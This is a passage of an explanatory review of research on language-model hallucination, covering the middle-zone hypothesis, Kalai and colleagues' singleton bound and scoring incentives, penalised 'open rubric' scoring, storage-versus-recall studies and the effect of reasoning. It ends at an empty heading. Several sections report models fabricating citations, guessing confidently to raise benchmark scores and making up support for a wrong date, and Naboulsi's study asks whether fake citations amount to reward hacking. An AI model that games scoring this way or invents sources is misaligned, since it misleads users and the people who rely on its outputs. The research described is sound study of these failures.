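The middle-zone hypothesis predicts that hallucination rates are low for invented items, highest at some middle level of familiarity, and low again for famous items. This is because, as an item becomes more familiar, a model attempts more answers but gets a smaller share of them wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model attempts multiplied by the share of those attempts that are wrong.

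The figures below are hypothetical and show how the peak arises.

| Item | Questions attempted | Attempts that are wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Niche | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Famous | 98% | 5% | about 5% |

The hallucination rate rises from invented to niche items because attempts grow by a factor of 3.5, while the share of attempts that are wrong falls only from 100% to 70%. If a model attempted 60% of the questions about invented items instead of 20%, its hallucination rate on those would be 60%, and the peak in the middle would disappear even though the model still answered more often as items became more familiar.

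The prediction therefore applies only to models that abstain often enough. A model that answers every question should do worst on invented items and improve steadily with familiarity. Several small models behave like this. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. The model got about two thirds of 153 obscure questions wrong and declined none. A typical question was who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The winner was Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about things after its training cut-off, and nearly all of those questions included a year. Recent dates seem to have triggered the refusals, with unfamiliarity playing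 little part.

Kazei found no distinct internal feature for making things up and concluded that the model studied attempted an answer by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declined by default. The idea that recognition switches off a refusal may therefore apply only to models trained to have a strong tendency to decline.

Kazei's interventions support one premise of the hypothesis, that a model's decision to answer is separate from its knowledge. Pushing the model's internal state away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Pushing it toward refusal made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, although only about a third continued as real refusals.

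*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a larger survey of how well models recognise real people, also found differences between models. Little-recognised groups drew many refusals overall, but some models always produced a confident biography. The high refusal rates are a problem for a simple version of the hypothesis, since these people exist and presumably have some traces online. Perhaps those traces were too faint to trigger recognition.

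That reply is fair, but it could make the hypothesis fit almost any result. If models answer questions about an item wrongly, a defender can say the item was in the middle zone, and if models decline, that the item was below that zone. To avoid this circularity, researchers need to measure familiarity separately from the answers, either by counting mentions in the training data or by reading it from the model's internal activity before it answers.

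Brzezinka did the second of these with Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the twelve models that declined questions by default. Among 42 well-known athletes, the model declined questions about seven, mostly those with lower familiarity scores, which fits the hypothesis. Among obscure and invented athletes, the score did not predict which ones the model declined. This fits the hypothesis poorly, because a trace of familiarity should matter most at the boundary between those two groups. Artificially adding a familiarity signal reduced refusals on unknown entities from 73% to zero, but Che and Li's warning about unnatural values may apply to this steering.

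### From names to paper titles

All the interventions described here used the names of people, places, films, songs or other products. They show that changing a model's internal familiarity signal can change whether it answers, though the effect varies greatly between models and methods. It is still an inference that a few citations create such a signal for a paper and that the signal then triggers a wrong answer. Even the Karpathy test tested recognition of an author, since the question contained no paper title.

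Film and song titles are the closest comparison to paper titles, because they also consist of ordinary words. The features that distinguished "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men" responded to the particular combination of words, as recognizing a paper title would require. But "12 Angry Men" is a famous film, while "The demographic and serological characteristics of COVID-19 convalescent plasma donors" is longer, far rarer, and made up of terms that appear together in many other papers.

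A model might therefore find the topic familiar without recognising the paper. But topic familiarity alone would not explain HalluHard's result, because the invented physics title also uses familiar terms, and a model that responded only to the topic should have been just as ready to name its authors. The hypothesis works only if the model detects something specific to the real title. Researchers could look for this by comparing the model's internal responses to real and slightly altered titles, then checking whether the difference predicts which questions the model attempts.

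## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

Fan and colleagues write that a model is "incentivized to guess" about niche items. They take this idea from *Why language models hallucinate*, a preprint posted in September 2025 by Kalai, Nachum and Zhang of OpenAI and Vempala of Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The revised paper makes two independent arguments: that pretraining makes some false answers statistically unavoidable, and that false answers persist after post-training because most tests give higher scores to models that guess.

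### Facts that appear only once

The statistical argument compares generating statements with judging them. Suppose a model has to sort a mixture of true statements and plausible errors, half of each. It can do this without extra training, because it assigns every statement a probability. Statements above some cut-off count as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

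error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when judging.

If nothing in the training text helps a model tell a true birthday from a false one, it will therefore also produce false birthdays.

The proof's main condition is that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. The proof needs only a weak form of calibration. Pretraining pushes models towards it, because a model whose probabilities were too high or too low overall could predict the training text better by rescaling them. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, since real text is full of definite statements.

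For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that answer a question that appears only once in the data. A calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining) should hallucinate at roughly this rate or higher. Suppose the training data contains ten statements about birthdays. Six are about Albert Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and the other two, taken from obituaries, are each about a different local person. Only the two from obituaries are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%.

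Singletons matter, even though a model could memorize them, because they indicate how much the data has missed. If a fifth of the examples are about people who appear only once, about a fifth of new questions will probably be about people who don't appear at all. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A model can only guess the birthdays of these missing people, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. The errors that the theorem guarantees are therefore about facts the model never saw.

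In full, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, because the third term is larger. For yes-or-no questions *m* is 1, so the second term alone is 2 and the bound gives no information. DOIs have a huge number of possible wrong answers, so for them the second term practically vanishes.

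The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is picked at random, independently of the other answers. It also assumes that the training data contains no errors and that people ask about each subject as often as the data mentions it. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors when it fails. The bound holds even if the data includes many examples of "I don't know".

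DOIs fit these assumptions fairly well, although parts of them follow a pattern. The DOI of the *Nature* article, for example, contains codes for the journal and the year as well as a five-digit article number.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in models whose training data they controlled. They trained simple models, which predict each word only from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also found the link when they fine-tuned language models on biographies. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala, so the review was less independent than it could have been.

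Authors publicize their published papers, so a typical one appears on a personal web page, in a CV, on a preprint server and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect references to have a low singleton rate, yet models are known for making them up. The researchers suggest that the model itself could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. So the singleton rate probably doesn't explain many of the errors on niche papers in HalluHard. The plasma donor paper, for example, has six citations, so its title may well appear more than six times online.

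### Why most tests favour a guess

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. So answering gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses real users' requests and has a language model grade the responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair response that contains hallucinations or other problems gets 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help the user gets only 3 or 4. An "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than a partly invented answer.

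A single instruction can change how often a model guesses. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini normally answered 16.0% of questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly, got 76.7% wrong and declined 1.5%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, but accuracy rose by almost six points, so the model would score higher on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

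The same experiment on larger models suggests that some guess by default and others don't. Based on the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 normally declined about 1% to 7% of questions, and telling them to guess barely changed their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 normally declined about a third, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. Kalai and colleagues' description of language models as "always in exam mode" therefore fits Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini poorly.

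### Penalising wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. A test sets a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

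Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving the right DOI for a niche paper. At *t* = 0, errors carry no penalty, so answering earns 0.05 points on average, which is better than abstaining. At *t* = 0.75, each error deducts 3 points, and the average score for answering is 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.80. The table adds two other thresholds and a fact the model is much surer of.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for an error | Average score with a 5% chance of being right | Average score with an 80% chance of being right |
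|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 | −1.00 |

The OpenAI preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2 points. Its own formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exams do, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing that each question state the penalty, a format they call an "open rubric", and that developers apply it to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards instead of building separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses does well under harsh scoring and one that often guesses does well under lenient scoring, regardless of which has learned more facts. Stating the penalty means a single model can adjust to both.

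To see whether this would change developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered the scores of all four large models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, even though it made fewer errors. With open rubrics, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the prompt told the model to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

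However, the models adjusted poorly to the stated penalties. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. This points to overconfidence as well as bad incentives, because a model that judged its chances accurately would have abstained often enough to avoid a negative score.

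### The gap between niche and invented items

The scoring argument explains why a model would answer a question about a niche paper, since a guess has some chance of being right. It does not by itself explain why models decline to answer more often when the paper is invented. A model can't be certain that a paper doesn't exist, so a guess about an invented title also seems to have a small chance of being right.

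That chance is the probability that the paper is real multiplied by the probability of getting the detail right if the paper is real. Suppose a model treats a niche title as 90% likely to be real and an invented one as 10% likely, and has a 5% chance of giving the right DOI for any real paper. Its estimated chance of being right is 4.5% for the niche paper and 0.5% for the invented one. With no penalty for errors, it should answer both.

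A gap appears only if the model can tell the two kinds of title apart and also needs some minimum confidence before it answers. In this example, the minimum would have to lie between 0.5% and 4.5%. It seems unlikely that developers would deliberately train a model to answer when it is about 95% likely to be wrong. Overconfidence is a more natural explanation. If the model acted as though its chance on the niche question were 60%, it would answer even with a minimum of 50%, while still declining the invented one. The negative scores under open rubrics make this plausible, although SimpleQA's questions are not about obscure papers.

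Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because guessing is rewarded, and Fan and colleagues add that niche items leave traces in the training data. The singleton theorem does not cover these traces. If a real paper never appeared in the training data, the model has no more information about it than about an invented paper. For a model to treat obscure real papers differently from invented ones, it must have some recognition signal, such as the features that respond to known and unknown names.

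Fan and colleagues' question templates include no scoring rule, so the models had to rely on habits from training. Repeating the 350 questions with open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the prompt, would help separate the explanations. If a model can tell niche titles from invented ones and also responds to incentives, the gap should shrink when it is told to guess, because it would answer both. The gap should also shrink under a severe penalty for wrong answers, because the model would decline both. If the gap stayed the same under every rule, incentives at the time of answering would explain little of it.

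### Do benchmark scores shape training?

Kalai and colleagues show that common benchmarks would reward guessing, but they did not trace how those benchmarks affected any model's training. A developer could report accuracy on a leaderboard and still train its model with a different scoring rule. They reply that scores influence the whole development process, including the choice of data, architecture and training methods. If one version of a model guesses more and scores higher, the developer is more likely to keep it.

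Human preferences may create a similar incentive without a benchmark. In post-training, developers often collect people's judgements of which answer is better, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and reward models learn this bias.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, came closer to testing the effect of post-training by comparing the same models at different stages of training. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to measure, such as by adding impressive references that don't exist. The study used 12 saved versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, including the base model and the versions after each later training stage for each of three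 model families. Naboulsi fixed the predictions and methods before collecting any answers.

The 900 questions covered US case law, science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about obscure works cited 2 to 49 times, and a third had no real work as an answer. An answer counted as fabricated if it included at least one fake citation, and answers without citations counted as not fabricated. On questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage of training.

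That increase is huge, but the starting rate was low largely because base models rarely cited anything. One base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for its finished version. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which use preferences or rewards, added much less. If rewards for guessing were the direct cause, one would expect these later stages to add more.

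Kalai and colleagues could reply that benchmark scores also influence which example answers developers choose for training. This is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to test, because almost any change in training could then count as an effect of benchmarks. A simpler explanation is that models imitate the examples. If nearly all of them give a confident answer with references, the model learns to produce such answers whether or not it knows the facts.

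Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure works, where a model tends to cite something but is unlikely to recall the right source. Instead, the increase was about as steep for obscure works as for famous ones, and adding three more models gave the same result. The increase was less steep for questions with no real answer. This fits the direction of HalluHard's gap, but Naboulsi notes that the rate for those questions may have had less room to rise.

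Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%, while asking for a longer answer without citations had a much smaller effect. HalluHard's main benchmark also asks for citations in every prompt, so the request itself may contribute to its high hallucination rates. But the templates for the short questions about niche and invented items don't ask for sources.

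Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on the number and format of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the final version of a model higher than the base version in about 86% of comparisons, mostly because the final version included more citations. A developer who used such a scorer would reward fake references, but this doesn't show that any developer did. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. Proof would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

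### Does the bound apply to finished chatbots?

The singleton bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can worsen calibration. The OpenAI preprint reprints charts comparing GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers, and less closely afterwards. Poor calibration makes *δ* larger in the formula, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate and can remove the guarantee.

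Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. OpenAI's blog post argues more simply that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain.

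Fine-tuning experiments by Miao and Kearns also show that the bound still allows hallucinations to be reduced by making a model less calibrated. Repeating a small share of the training examples, as little as 5%, made the models overconfident about those facts and reduced hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups. The fine-tuning taught models new biographies, though, while a chatbot's post-training mainly teaches it how to respond. The experiments support the link between rare facts, calibration and errors, but they can't be used to calculate a minimum hallucination rate for the models in HalluHard.

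The objection therefore shows that the singleton rate should not be used to predict a chatbot's errors. It is weaker against the broader explanation that pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge and later training determines whether the model guesses when it reaches one.

### Would users accept more abstention?

Harsh penalties for wrong answers could produce a chatbot that people find useless. Even without them, GPT-5-mini declined almost two thirds of the SimpleQA questions. WildBench's low marks for unhelpful responses may reflect what many users want. If so, a developer that trained its model to abstain more could lose customers as well as leaderboard rank.

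Kalai and colleagues reply that the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. The harm from a wrong reference also varies. Someone trying to find a paper can check a suggested DOI in seconds, but a false author list in a legal filing or a medical review might go unnoticed. With open rubrics, a test can measure whether a model adjusts to these differences.

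However, they admit that users rarely state a confidence threshold when asking a question. A model that avoids guessing when the prompt specifies a 3-point penalty may still guess when someone simply asks for a DOI, so it also has to judge from context how serious an error would be.

The preprint also mentions hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions as ways to express uncertainty without simply refusing to answer. For the plasma donor paper, a model could say that it doesn't know the DOI but that the paper probably dates from 2020 or soon after, and recommend searching for the exact title. Most current benchmarks would give that response no more credit than an invented DOI.

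## The view that the model stores the fact but fails to recall it

A model may have a fact stored in its weights but fail to retrieve it when asked, whereas the incentive argument assumes that the model guesses because it lacks the fact. It could have learned who wrote a niche paper and still give the wrong names. Training it on more text about the paper would then address the wrong problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel, makes the most detailed case for this view. In the title, empty shelves are facts the model never stored, and lost keys are facts it stored but can't retrieve.

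### How to tell a missing fact from a lost one

The researchers had no access to the weights or training data of commercial models, so they used the models' answers to judge which facts were stored. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and gave each model the text that comes before the fact, typically about 100 words. For example, the passage on the Scottish band Love and Money stops after saying that three former members of another group formed it "along with bassist", and the model had to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second task used the same passage but ended with a direct question. A fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task.

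The recall test left out the passage and used four questions. Two asked for the bassist, in different wordings, and two gave the bassist and asked for the band. To pass, a model had to be right more than half the time on all four. The models took this test with and without reasoning (also called thinking), the text a model generates before its final answer. They always did the storage tasks without reasoning, so that they could not work out the answer from other facts.

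The strongest of the 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%. Size helped mostly with storage. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% in the largest, but recall failures remained common.

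The researchers compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones it had stored, a gap of about 21 points. By these figures, it had stored about 86% of the rare facts it failed to recall.

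### Two tests of unequal difficulty

Part of this gap could come from the scoring rules, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show storage but all four tasks to show recall. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing any single task about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, and that the results are independent. It would seem to have stored 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but to recall only 85% and 63%. These recall figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's, even though storage and recall tasks are equally hard in this example.

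The example overstates the effect because it assumes that results are independent, when a model that fails one wording of a question will often fail the other. The effect still makes the comparison of a 5-point gap with a 21-point gap weaker evidence than it looks.

The multiple-choice results avoid this problem. Without answer options, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce.

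Word order might matter for papers too. Reference lists usually print the authors before the title, so a question that gives the title and asks for the authors reverses that order. A model might complete a reference correctly from the authors' names and still fail HalluHard's author question.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts in the internal activity of three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used roughly 1,700 questions, which asked who a person's spouse was, which company made a product, which record label a musician was with, or who wrote a particular work. Each model answered every question about 1,000 times, and a language model marked the answers. If the correct answer from the dataset never came up, the researchers added it to the model's answers.

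They then measured how well different scoring methods ranked the answers to each question:

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma was most likely to generate "BMW", and the correct answer was the more likely one in only three pairs, so *K* was 0.375. A simple classifier that used Gemma's internal activity ranked all eight pairs correctly. The researchers had trained it on other questions, so it could not have learned this answer in training.

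Across the three models, the classifier's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method based on the models' output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

However, ranking an answer first is easier than recalling it. In the Volvo example, the classifier gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% probability of being correct, but ranked it first because the wrong answers scored far lower. Most of the models' failures also remain unexplained. When each model gave its single most likely answer, average accuracy was 21.2%. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. So for about two thirds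 of the questions, the classifier did not pick a correct answer even when one was on the list. The models may never have stored those facts, or a simple classifier may have been unable to detect them.

### Why reasoning is a test of this view

Reasoning can help a model retrieve a stored fact, but it can't supply a fact that the weights contain no information about. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove this for facts that follow no pattern. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the trained model holds an amount of information *I* about the right one, then however long the model reasons,

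chance of error ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2)/log *m*.

Suppose a model has worked out all of a DOI except a random five-digit number, so that *m* is 100,000. If it has no information about that number, *I* is zero and the formula caps its accuracy at about 6%. This bound is loose, since the model's real chance of guessing the number is one in 100,000. The proof does not cover details that a model can infer, such as the paper's publication year.

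The Wikipedia experiment fits this argument. Thinking helped models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. The models may have inferred some of the facts in that 20%, and may have stored others that the storage tasks missed. Thinking also raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare stored facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3.

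Reasoning helps even with questions that have no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found two causes. One is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA questions rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% with reasoning off.

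The other cause is that stating related facts helps the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra, the correct answer. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it only the names of the first nine kings.

The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. The risk is probably greater for niche items, because the facts most closely related to an obscure paper are likely to be obscure too.

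### HalluHard's results with and without reasoning

Fan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning off and on, at the default effort level. The table gives hallucination rates without reasoning, then with it. The rates are percentages of responses for coding and of claims for the rest.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 → 46.9 | 91.1 → 87.3 | 92.8 → 83.8 | 50.3 → 41.2 |
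| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 → 33.5 | 79.4 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 74.0 | 36.8 → 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 → 55.7 | 90.1 → 88.6 | 89.0 → 88.1 | 67.8 → 74.6 |

Reasoning helped the two OpenAI models in most subjects. It made little difference to DeepSeek, except in coding, where DeepSeek did worse with it. The improvements on research questions were small, about 4 points.

For law, the researchers also varied the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with none, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Most of the improvement came from turning reasoning on. The 4.7-point rise from low to medium may be chance, since the margin of error on that difference would be about 3.4 points if all the claims were independent, and probably wider if they weren't. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed, going from 46.2% at low effort to 44.7% at medium and 44.8% at high. Fan and colleagues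 point out that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to go wrong. The number of different sources Opus cited rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high.

GPT-5.2 hallucinated less with reasoning even though it made more claims. The judge's sample contained 1,267 claims without reasoning and 1,477 at high effort. The hallucination rates imply that supported claims rose from about 680 to 1,100, while unsupported claims fell from about 590 to 380. This could reflect better recall, but a model answering an open legal question can choose which cases to cite, and reasoning may have led it to choose better-known ones.

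In coding, reasoning helped most with the less popular languages. GPT-5's hallucination rate fell by 22 points on Scala and 13 on Elixir, but rose by 6 on Python. GPT-5.2 also improved on Scala, Elixir and R and got worse on Python. This resembles the larger benefit for rare Wikipedia facts, although there was also more room for improvement where hallucination rates were higher. With only 150 responses per language, the increases on Python could be due to chance.

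### Recovering the answer or noticing that it is missing

A lower hallucination rate does not show that a model recalled more, because reasoning can also lead it to decline. In this hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions about niche items:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Reasoning recovers stored facts | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Reasoning leads the model to decline | 20 | 30 | 50 |

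The hallucination rate falls from 50% to 30% in both cases, but only the first improvement supports the view that the model had stored the missing answers.

With thinking on, GPT-5.2 abstained more often on HalluHard's short questions, which fits the second pattern. Fan and colleagues suggest that "effective thinking" makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge, so it declines to answer when it knows too little. DeepSeek abstained less often with thinking on, in line with AbstentionBench, an earlier test in which reasoning reduced abstention. The recall view predicts that thinking would also help GPT-5.2 give more correct answers about niche items, but the researchers do not discuss whether it did.

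Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects by testing 14 models on factual questions at different levels of reasoning. More reasoning rarely improved accuracy by much. Grok 3 mini hallucinated less on SimpleQA when it reasoned more, but in 93.1% of the cases where a hallucination disappeared, the model declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Other models attempted more questions and made more errors when they reasoned more. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new hallucinations on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one case, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005" while making up support for the date, which was wrong.

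These results seem to contradict the Wikipedia experiment, but most of the 14 models were already reasoning at the lowest setting. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reasoning can be better than none and find that the benefit of adding more soon levels off. GPT-5.2's legal results follow roughly this pattern.

### From Wikipedia to a paper with six citations

The finding that strong models store nearly everything applies to facts that models were unusually likely to have stored. The Google and Technion researchers chose such facts so that they could also test small models. They used Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training data. Even the least-viewed fifth of its pages are encyclopedia entries, and other websites widely copy and paraphrase Wikipedia. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of text.

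The DOI of the plasma donor paper is a much harder case. A fact about a band can appear on many web pages in different wordings, while this DOI may appear only on the publisher's page, in a few databases and in some of the six papers that cite it. A model may have stored the paper's title and topic but not its DOI, in which case reasoning could not recover it.

Training models to recall better has also helped less with difficult or obscure facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Performance rose by 9.9% on that test but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA, whose questions are harder. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to write down connecting facts before answering. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 51.2% with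 ordinary reasoning to 59.5% for one model, and from 60.1% to 62.3% for the other. The gains were smaller on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects: from 17.8% to 21.2% and from 22.3% to 22.5%. The models may not have stored the obscure facts, or this kind of training may not help the models recall them.

The recall view also doesn't explain why a model answers instead of declining. In the Wikipedia experiment, the prompts asked for only the answer, and the models almost always gave one. A stored fact that a model can't recall might still lead it to treat the subject as familiar and answer. If so, the recall view is compatible with the middle-zone hypothesis.

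Researchers could run the storage test on niche papers. For the plasma donor paper, they could give a model the authors, title, journal and year, in the format of a reference list, and see whether it completes the DOI. If it does but fails when asked HalluHard's question, the problem is recall. If it fails both times, the model may never have stored the DOI.

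## Do errors increase as a subject becomes rarer?

All three explanations imply that models make fewer errors about famous papers than about obscure ones. HalluHard does not report that comparison, but other researchers have looked for the same pattern in encyclopedia subjects, court cases, medical codes and academic references. Most found it, but two studies found almost no link between rarity and errors.

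Outsiders can seldom count how often a subject is mentioned in training data, so researchers estimate rarity in other ways. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the PopQA questions, used the monthly page views of Wikipedia articles, on the hypothesis that models memorise less about subjects the web rarely discusses. Page views are easy to obtain, but they measure how much people read about a subject rather than how much text about it a model could learn from. They also don't exist for subjects without a Wikipedia article, and a paper with six citations is unlikely to have one.

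### Early results on names and court cases

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,919 names from real chatbot conversations to include subjects outside Wikipedia. About half the names had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each name. They measured rarity by perplexity, which here means how improbable each name was according to Llama 3 8B, a small language model. As names became rarer, models without web search wrote markedly fewer paragraphs in which every fact was correct. However, the score also counts declining to write a paragraph as a failure, so the drop combines errors and refusals. Claude 3 Opus, which had one of the largest drops, declined to write about roughly 16% of the names.

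*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with more than 800,000 questions about US federal court cases. The models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases and the most about cases from district courts, the lowest level. Part of that difference comes from the questions. One gives a case's citation, which reveals the level of the court, and asks which court decided the case. A citation to the Supreme Court's series identifies the court, but 94 district courts share a series, so the question is much harder for district cases however well known they are.

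A comparison within the Supreme Court avoids this problem. The researchers ranked its cases by their position in the network of citations between cases, and error rates fell sharply above about the 90th percentile for three of the four models. Abstentions were rare and did not count as errors, so the drop reflects fewer wrong answers. But among the regional appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

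### Recalling references

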